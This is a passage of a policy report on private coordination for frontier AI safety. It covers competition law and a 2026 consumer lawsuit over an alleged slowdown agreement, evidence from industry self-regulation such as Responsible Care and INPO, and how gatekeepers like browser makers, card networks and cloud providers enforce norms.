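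### The European guidelines

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more specific than the American cases. An agreement on a standard will normally be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- Every competitor in the affected market can take part in writing the standard.
- The procedure is transparent.
- Nobody is obliged to comply with the standard.
- Anyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

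A contract that requires A, B and C to test their models fails the third condition. The contract could still be legal, but the three companies would have to assess its actual effects on competition. If it restricted competition, they would need to show that its benefits outweighed the harm, that consumers got a fair share of those benefits, that the restriction was necessary, and that enough competition remained.

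The Commission accepts that a small group may sometimes need to write a standard. The group may be able to limit participation for a short time to make quick progress, if it consults everyone else at the major stages. An emergency test that expires unless a wider committee approves it could fit this exception.

The same guidelines contain more generous terms for sustainability standards, which may bind the companies that choose to take part. These companies must leave others free to stay out, give them access to the results, and not exchange sensitive information they don't need. The standard must also either leave prices and quality largely unaffected or cover no more than 20% of the market. A norm against AI-assisted cyberattacks may not count as a sustainability standard. If it did, the leading developers would probably exceed the 20% limit, so they would have to show that their tests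 didn't raise prices much.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on pacing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, as summarised by Holland & Knight. First, developers would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits, such as not developing a model further until it had passed certain checks. Finally, governments would extend the limits worldwide. Amodei admitted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult. He asked the US government to mediate the companies' discussions or to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety.

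Three of his competitors responded that day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said they agreed.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this made subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition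 is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. They trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior staff at several AI companies signed a statement saying that competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down alone.

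The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs facts that suggest an actual agreement, since companies often behave alike without one. Praising a rival's essay isn't clearly a promise to slow down, and Altman's most concrete promise was to admit evaluators, which OpenAI could do alone. But the plaintiffs might point to other contacts. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Those conversations might have been entirely about security flaws, or might have included the pace of development.

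The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. They sued six days after the essay, which left little time for any slowdown to affect the products.

The claims remain unproven. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, still describes the case as a new lawsuit, and there were no reports of a ruling by early December.

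### Whether AI companies need an exemption

Lawyers were discussing the problem well before the lawsuit. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause Anthropic had suggested.

AI companies have taken different positions on exemptions from competition law. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, while Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin its safety work. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

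Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was sceptical. He said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said on 17 September that the department was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity. He also said that any frontier developer could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one.

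Two former officials also thought an exemption was unnecessary. Mondaq, a website that publishes legal commentary, quotes Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, as saying that existing laws apply to AI. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

Kanter's argument works well for warnings about attacks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of a particular attack. That statement doesn't cover an agreement on how fast to train models or when to release them, which is what Amodei's second step might require. A developer told that it needs no exemption for safety may therefore still not know whether it can lawfully discuss a pause.

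Guidance could reduce this uncertainty without changing the law. A developer can also ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. But neither protects a developer from private lawsuits like the one in September. Congress could provide that protection, though an exemption broad enough to cover a joint slowdown could also protect an ordinary cartel.

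The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives a safety body some protection. Under the Act, a standards body that notifies the government of its work can limit its antitrust liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, it must be open and balanced and offer an appeal, requirements much like the fair-process tests for standards bodies. The Act protects the body but not the companies that take part in it.

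The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts the business group consulted opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One expert doubted, because of the decision about the engineers, that agencies could weigh safety against a loss of competition at all.

The government has been slow to provide that guidance. The FTC and Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026. There were no reports that they issued the replacement, or any new guidance on AI safety, between October and early December.

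### Do safety norms protect the leading companies?

Ferguson's remark about moats is part of an older dispute. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", or turning regulation to its own advantage. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe the danger is real.

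A sincere company can still propose a rule that helps it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. If A has revenue of $20 billion a year and J has $10 million, a $2 million test costs A 0.01% of its revenue and J 20%, whatever A's motives for supporting the test.

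After Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, Sacks more specifically accused Anthropic of lobbying for a law that would cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, frontier models are trained with about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times as many. Sacks argued that the lower threshold would burden small companies, including those that adapt open-weight models. The lobbying claim comes from a political opponent, and the EU already uses 10²⁵ in its AI law. The gap is still worth explaining, since a higher threshold could cover the leading companies and spare many smaller ones.

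Amodei answered the general charge in August. Fortune (2026) reports that he said treating all regulation as either capture or a limit on corporate power is too simple, and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies. His second essay supports this to some extent. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as opposing any law that would let companies escape liability for harm merely by complying with it, though a company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for such a law.

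It is more useful to compare how much a rule reduces risk with what it costs small competitors than to discuss motives, which cannot settle the dispute. It also helps to ask whether a cheaper rule would work as well. If independent laboratories could run J's test for $200,000 and catch the same flaws, a body that insisted on the $2 million version would need to justify the extra cost.

Antitrust law offers only limited help against a self-serving rule. It can apply to a private body that uses its norm to exclude J, but it generally doesn't stop A from asking Congress for a law with the same effect. J would have to oppose that proposal in Congress.

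### A checklist for refusing a developer

An admission rule is less likely to break competition law if it meets five conditions. Suppose A, B and C run a safety body that certifies only its members, and the main cloud hosts now require its certificate. H, an open-weight developer, applies to join. Eleven weeks later, the body writes to H that it is "not a suitable partner at this time".

| Condition | What the body did to H | What it should have done |
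|---|---|---|
| Objective criteria that relate to safety | Rejected H as unsuitable | Published the tests and security measures it requires |
| Written reasons | Gave one vague sentence | Named the criterion H failed and how H could meet it |
| Independent appeal | Told H to write to the membership committee, which B chairs | Sent the appeal to people who don't compete with H |
| Access to the standard without membership | Certified only members | Tested anyone's models at cost |
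| No exchange of commercial plans | Circulated H's release date and prices to A, B and C | Had independent staff keep any confidential details |

H could argue, as Radiant Burners did, that the body refused approval arbitrarily and that the refusal cut H off from something it needed. H would have a stronger case if the committee's minutes showed that B worried about losing customers to H's free models. If the hosts didn't require the certificate, H would find it much harder to prove that the refusal harmed competition, although the body would still have treated H badly.

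Suppose the body corrects all five mistakes but refuses H again, this time because every certified developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. This criterion is clear and relates to safety, but no open-weight developer can meet it. The body should have evidence that withdrawal prevents serious harm, and should consider whether stricter tests before release would protect the public equally well. If so, it should let H take those tests instead. If not, it has a reasonable defence for refusing H. Companies that compete with H should not vote on the decision.

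## Checking that members behave better

If a safety body turns a developer away, buyers will assume that the developers it admitted are safer. They may be right, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to the body. Restricting membership protects the public only if joining changes how developers behave.

### Three explanations for the same difference

Careful developers may join because the rules require little that they don't already do, which is a selection effect. Careless developers may join because membership shields them from criticism, which economists call adverse selection. Developers may also become more careful after joining. Only this change in conduct reduces the risk, and it can happen alongside either kind of selection.

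Suppose independent testers count the dangerous flaws in each developer's models in the year before a body opens and again two years later. The table gives average counts in three invented cases.

| What happened | Members before | Members after | Outsiders before | Outsiders after | Effect of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers joined | 10 | 8 | 20 | 18 | None |
| Careless developers joined for cover | 30 | 28 | 20 | 18 | None |
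| Membership changed conduct | 20 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 8 fewer flaws |

In the later figures, members are safer than outsiders in both the top and bottom rows, so telling the two cases apart requires comparing how much each group changed. In the bottom row, members' flaws fell by 10 and outsiders' by 2, so membership accounts for a fall of 8. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

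The method assumes that members and outsiders would have changed by the same amount without the body. That could be wrong if careless developers have more easy fixes left to make. It also assumes that the body doesn't affect outsiders. If the members in the bottom row shared their fixes with outsiders, and outsiders' flaws fell to 12, the estimated effect of membership would be a fall of only 2, even though the body had helped both groups.

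Accidents would be a more direct measure than flaws, but there may be too few to show whether members have improved. If each of the ten developers has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, the industry will have about two in a decade. A norm that halved the risk would leave about one, and nobody could tell whether the drop was due to the norm or to luck. A body therefore has to track something more frequent, such as near misses, skipped tests or flaws that outside testers find.

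### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry provides much better data. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Five years later, the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to adopt it.

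The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies had reported to the government. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

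Companies were more likely to belong if they were large, well known or mainly made chemicals. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong, which fits the theory that some joined to shield themselves from criticism. But King and Lenox note that members may have appeared to pollute more only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

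Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies. This second test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Neither test gave any sign that membership had helped.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even though non-members had done at least as well. Non-members also began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members kept to roughly their earlier pace. The programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. If so, it may have reduced non-members' pollution and made its own members look worse by comparison.

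Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and dealt with selection more directly. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership.

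By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled roughly four years of progress. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the draft, which covered fewer plants and mainly measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average and increases of 7% to 9% in some versions of the analysis.

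The method would also fail if conditions at one plant affected another in some other way. If Dow used its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, the estimate would make membership look better than it was. If companies with one badly run plant tend to run all their plants badly, the estimate might make membership look worse than it was.

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching each member's plant with a similar one outside the programme gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

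Responsible Care may have worked better for accidents than for emissions because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. If so, an AI body could find it easier to make members protect their models from theft than to make them prevent strangers from misusing them.

### Adding outside certification

Responsible Care at first let companies grade themselves, which was an obvious weakness, and from 2005 it required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme before and after the change. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar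 comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

Despite these results, certification may have had a small benefit that was hard to detect. Its value also depends on what the certifiers check. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes optional verification that the association introduced in 1994. The verifiers would confirm that a company had a written plan for responding to a chemical spill in transit, but wouldn't judge whether the plan would work.

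An AI auditor could make the same mistake. A company could meet the White House Accord's first requirements by forming the team, hiring the auditor and making the announcement, and still release a model that helps people attack hospitals. The auditor would have to try to get past the company's controls to find out whether they work.

### ISO 14001

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 has a better record. Potoski and Prakash analysed more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. After allowing for how likely each facility was to seek certification, they found that certified facilities complied with the law better than similar uncertified ones. In a companion study, they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more.

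ISO 14001 requires outside audits but doesn't require companies to publish the results. Potoski and Prakash call this a "weak sword", in contrast to programmes that also publicise and punish failures. Their findings suggest that even a programme that relies on audits alone can change conduct.

It is hard to say why outside audits seem to have helped in one programme and not the other. Chemical companies had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in their trade association, so some may have joined the association for its lobbying and other services. ISO 14001 offers a company little besides the standard and its certificate. Government inspectors also checked whether certified facilities obeyed the Clean Air Act, so the auditors weren't the only people who might find a violation. AI developers that join a body for its political influence may resemble the chemical companies more closely than the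 companies certified under ISO 14001.

### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at all their plants. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

INPO puts pressure on its members in several ways:

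- Its inspectors, including staff borrowed from other operators, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work as well as reading documents.
- It gives each plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the companies' chief executives discuss them at a private meeting, where a poor one is embarrassing.
- The industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poorly run plant costs its owner more.
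- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, can shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the NRC.

Private and public pressure can combine, as they did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO strongly criticised the company's senior managers, and the company's chairman and president left the following year.

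Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But he could not compare members with outsiders, because every American operator joined. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO.

In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, argues that AI companies could learn from this history because they too are "hostages of one another", but he warns against taking the comparison too far.

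| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes; support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979 | Probably, at least for the best-known companies |
| Few companies | Yes | Yes at the frontier, but more can build slightly weaker models |
| Weak competition | Yes; most were local utilities with regulated prices | No; they compete for the same customers |
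| Inspectors can find what they need to inspect | Yes; a reactor is hard to hide | Not always; anyone can copy and hide a model's weights |
| Insurers reward good ratings | Yes | No established equivalent |
| A regulator can stop operations | Yes | Not through a US federal licence like a reactor's |

Weak competition may matter as much as the regulator. An operator in Pennsylvania could show an engineer from Illinois its worst mistakes without losing customers to her company. If one AI company's engineers inspected another's unreleased model, they might learn how to build a better one. Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies review one another's advanced models before release, according to Live Science. These reviews would need to protect trade secrets, for example by barring inspectors from returning to a competitor for a year.

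Operators may be more open with inspectors because INPO keeps its reports private, but people who live near a plant can't check how INPO rated it. An AI body that kept its ratings private would need to show them to someone with the power to act.

### Scores for AI companies

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. Two researchers independently scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

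The average score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, the same gap that would result from changing Palantir's score from no marks to full marks.

A score shows what a company discloses, which may differ from what it does. For example, developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, but may not disclose how they do it because that could help thieves. Some high scores are also misleading. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they had no models that produced either.

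The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself helped to earn one of the 30 points, but that explains only about a tenth of the gap. The Forum's admission rule probably explains more, because it requires safety practices much like those that earn points. The Forum may have made its members more careful, or it may have admitted companies that would have scored well anyway.

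Wang and colleagues scored each company only once and included none that had refused to sign, so their results can't show whether signing the commitments or joining the Forum changed any company's conduct. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. A researcher could score what each had published before that date and again a year later, then compare the change with the change at Nvidia and IBM. With only two new members, this would still be weak evidence.

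The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also grades companies that haven't joined any governance body. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the part of its summer 2025 index on "existential safety", which is how well companies are preparing to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. An A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

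Among the Frontier Model Forum's members, Anthropic scored 1.0, Google DeepMind 0.77, OpenAI 0.67 and Meta 0.33. Outside the Forum, xAI scored 0.23, and Zhipu AI and DeepSeek scored zero. The members averaged 0.69 and the other three companies 0.08, but no member got more than a D. Zhipu and DeepSeek scored the same, although only Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments. These grades are more than a year old and cover only one kind of preparation. Like the White House scores, they can't show whether membership caused the difference.

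An AI body could learn more from an experiment on its own members. Suppose the members release 60 models a year. Before each release, the body decides by lottery whether to tell the developer that inspectors will retest the model. Independent testers later examine all 60. If the models whose developers expected an inspection have fewer dangerous flaws, inspection is changing how developers behave. This experiment wouldn't measure the whole effect of membership, but it wouldn't need outsiders to cooperate, and 60 releases provide more evidence than ten companies.

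### Sanctions short of expulsion

A body that catches a member skipping tests can tell the other members, tell the public, suspend some of the member's privileges or expel it. A contract may also allow fines.

The chemical association relied mostly on embarrassment, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At first, only a consultant knew how each company was doing. From 1996, the association gave the names of the slowest companies to a committee of its board, whose members urged those companies to do more. In 2000, it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the codes and send everyone the list. Nash reports that some companies apparently resigned under this pressure, though the association said it had never expelled anyone.

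Lenox and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade associations' programmes suggests that a credible threat of expulsion can also discourage dirtier companies from joining to look cleaner than they are. With only four programmes, the comparison can't rule out other differences between them as the explanation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Clear and impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties, also seem necessary.

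Publicity takes little effort, but if the body publishes every near miss, members have a reason to stop reporting them. The body could instead keep honest reports confidential and publish the name of any member that hid an incident or refused an inspection, so that hiding a mistake would be riskier than reporting it.

### Expelling a dangerous member

Expelling a careless developer removes its certificate but also frees it from its contract. Suppose all ten developers belong to the body, and each would have a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident without testing. Nine follow the testing norm, which cuts their risk to 0.2% each. J skips half its tests, and its risk is 1%. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 2.8%. If the body expels J and J stops testing altogether, that chance rises to 3.8%.

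But tolerating J could be worse. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone compels the few free riders. If the other nine see J go unpunished and let their risk rise to 0.5% each, the chance of an accident is 5.4%. In this example, expelling J is safer if keeping it would push each of the others' risk above about 0.31%.

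The body can avoid some of this dilemma by separating J's privileges from its duties. It could suspend J's certificate, vote and right to advertise its membership while still requiring tests and sending it urgent security fixes. J would lose business and influence, but its models would be no more dangerous than before. The body could then reserve expulsion for members that refuse inspections or keep cheating after a suspension, since their membership would add little safety anyway. J should still get written reasons and an independent appeal.

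A member could resign as soon as an investigation began. To discourage this, the membership contract could require members to keep testing their models and admitting inspectors for a year after they resigned or were expelled. Each member could pay a deposit in proportion to its revenue and lose it if it broke these terms. Stricter exit terms would make some developers more reluctant to join, so the body would have to offer them more in return.

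## Reaching outsiders through suppliers and buyers

When a developer refuses to join a safety body, its suppliers and customers may still be able to make it test its models. Browser makers have pressured the companies that issue website security certificates in this way for more than a decade.

### How browser makers bind certificate issuers

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a digital document in which a company called an issuer vouches that whoever runs the site controls the bank's web address. Each browser comes with a list of trusted issuers. If the bank's issuer isn't on the list, visitors see a warning page.

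Website certificates create a weakest-link risk. A criminal who tricks one careless issuer into certifying a fake site can impersonate a bank, even if the bank bought its own certificate from a careful issuer.

Issuers and software makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* describe it as a voluntary gathering with no "regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Its rules still bind issuers that never joined, through five steps:

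1. Members vote on a rule. It needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the software makers' votes.
2. The Forum adds the rule to its Baseline Requirements, which first took effect in July 2012. The CA/Browser Forum (2026) notes in their introduction that they aren't mandatory for issuers until software suppliers adopt and enforce them.
3. Browser makers adopt them. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), every issuer whose website certificates Chrome trusts must follow the latest version.
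4. Issuers show that they comply. Google requires yearly outside audits and public reports of every failure. Since June 2026, issuers must also record each certificate in a public log before issuing it.
5. If an issuer breaks the rules, Google can remove it from Chrome's list or restrict which of its certificates Chrome accepts.

An issuer outside the Forum can ignore the first two steps, but it must pass the other three to sell certificates to ordinary websites.

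Browser makers can also impose rules that the Forum has rejected. In 2019, Google proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to about 13 months, partly so that faulty certificates would expire sooner. All seven software makers voted in favour, but the proposal failed because 20 of the 33 issuers voted against it (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). According to Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020), 82% of the 3,850 organisations that issuers had surveyed were also opposed.

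Apple adopted the limit anyway. Wilson (2020) announced on a public mailing list that Apple would build it into future versions of its operating systems. Issuers could still sell longer-lived certificates, but Apple's browser, Safari, wouldn't trust them.

In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which proposed shortening certificate lifetimes further, 25 issuers voted in favour, five abstained and none opposed. Better tools for renewing certificates automatically may explain part of this change in their votes, but issuers had also learned that outvoting the browser makers might achieve nothing. A safety body that relies on a gatekeeper to enforce its norm gives that gatekeeper considerable control over what the norm requires.

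### Symantec and Entrust

Membership of the Forum doesn't protect an issuer from removal. Symantec and Entrust both belonged to it when Google decided to stop trusting them.

In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec, which ran several well-known certificate brands. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that an investigation found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that those organisations' security was poor. An incident in 2015 had already weakened Google's confidence in Symantec.

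Google removed Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates in stages. Chrome would reject new certificates from Symantec's old systems after 1 December 2017, certificates issued before June 2016 from about April 2018, and the rest from about October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, rather than rebuild it.

Google announced on 27 June 2024 that it would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and no measurable progress after publicly reported incidents. The change applied to certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and older ones kept working until they expired. Writing for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) said the company was disappointed but understood what had led to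 the decision. Entrust could still vote in the Forum and was one of the five issuers that abstained in 2025.

Google used almost the same words about Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, according to The Stack's *Untrusted Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese Hungarian CAs*. Chrome stopped trusting their new certificates in August 2025.

These removals took between two months and almost two years. The delay gave websites time to switch to another issuer, which was fair because they had done nothing wrong. A dangerous AI model could spread around the world in a day, so a gatekeeper in the AI industry would often have to check a model before supplying a service, rather than withdraw it later.

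### Payment cards

The card industry binds far more companies, most of which have never heard of the body that writes the rules. In 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council to manage the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which covers how businesses protect card details.

A corner shop has a contract with the bank that processes its card payments, but none with this council and usually none with Visa. Visa's rules make the bank responsible for the shop's security, so the bank requires the shop to follow the standard. The shop must also use payment software and service providers that follow it. If thieves steal card numbers from the shop, Visa can charge the bank, and the bank's contract usually lets it pass the cost on to the shop.

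Banks can't inspect every shop, so the largest merchants need a formal yearly assessment, while most small ones assess themselves by questionnaire. Even a formal assessment can miss serious weaknesses. The retailer Target passed one in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million of its customers' card numbers.

Card companies are also reluctant to cut off a large customer. Heartland, one of the biggest American payment processors, revealed a huge theft of card data in January 2009. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March but let it keep processing payments on probation, and put it back on the list within about two months. Cutting Heartland off would have disrupted thousands of merchants and cost Visa money, since Visa earns fees on the payments that processors handle.

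### A test for gatekeepers

These two cases suggest four questions to ask before relying on a gatekeeper to enforce a norm:

- **How many substitutes exist?** A public website can't replace Chrome, because its visitors choose their own browsers. A shop could refuse Visa but would lose sales.
- **Can the gatekeeper see a breach?** Public logs let anyone examine the certificates an issuer has produced. A card company often learns about poor security only after a theft.
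- **Can it withdraw the service, and would that stop the harm?** Chrome can reject an issuer's certificates even after websites have installed them.
- **Does it gain by withdrawing?** Google loses few Chrome users by removing an issuer, since websites simply buy certificates elsewhere. Visa loses fees if it cuts off a processor.

A gatekeeper can be effective without a perfect answer to every question. Card companies have trouble detecting breaches, but they still get millions of shops to take some precautions. If a developer can easily replace the gatekeeper, though, the other three answers hardly matter.

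### Chips and computing power

A chip maker could refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to developers that don't agree to test their models. It would have a lot of leverage because few companies can supply these chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

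Belfield wants governments to control access to chips, but a private supplier would face some of the same practical problems. The chip maker knows who bought its chips but not how they are used. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. If the chip maker discovered such a run, it couldn't take back the chips it had sold, but it could refuse to sell the developer any more.

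Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are in a better position to stop a developer because they can see how much computing power a customer uses and can close its account. They could ask for an approved safety plan before a large training run, and for test results before the customer releases the model to the public.

Chip makers and cloud providers already place some limits on customers. Cloud providers generally ban illegal uses and attacks on other computers, for example. But as of early December 2026, no major chip maker or cloud provider had been reported to require developers to pass safety tests before releasing a model. A cloud provider's requirement would not affect developers that own their data centres, and a chip maker's would not affect those that already have enough chips or can buy them from a competitor.

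### Hosting sites and app stores

A hosting site could refuse to publish a model's weights until an approved laboratory had tested them. To make breaches easier to see, the laboratory could record a fingerprint of the tested file, a short code calculated from its contents, in a public log, and the site would accept only files that matched. Any change to the model would change its fingerprint, so the site would need a less demanding test for slightly modified models to avoid blocking thousands of harmless versions.

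Hugging Face has rules about content and lets developers restrict who can download their models, but it doesn't generally require a safety test before publication. It sometimes acts afterwards. In 2022, it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. People had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and the site couldn't delete their copies.

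Developers can also publish in other ways. In 2023, Mistral released models through a file-sharing network in which users send pieces of the file to one another, so no single host could refuse them. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a large hosting site in China. A rule at Hugging Face would therefore mainly bind developers that value its audience.

App stores could require each app to name the AI model it uses and show that the model has a safety certificate. Google's store already requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results inside the app, though this rule applies to the app rather than the underlying model. A certificate requirement would reach companies that want to be on people's phones, but it would miss models that people use through a website or run on their own computers.

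### Large customers

A bank or hospital group could refuse to buy AI services from a developer without a certificate. Buyers already use other standards this way. Microsoft, for example, asks some suppliers of AI systems for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI developed by SC 42, the international committee on AI. This certification shows that a supplier has procedures for managing risk, but not that a particular model is safe.

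A buyer has good reason to care about failures that would harm it. A hospital buying a model will want to know whether the model might leak patients' records, but it has less reason to ask whether criminals could use the model to attack a different hospital. A buyer that wants the model tested for misuse against others needs to write that into its contract, and may have to pay more for the model.

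This pressure works best on developers that earn most of their money from large organisations, and doesn't reach those that sell mainly to individuals or give their models away. A hospital can still refuse to install J's free model, but J loses no revenue when it does.

### Insurers as private regulators

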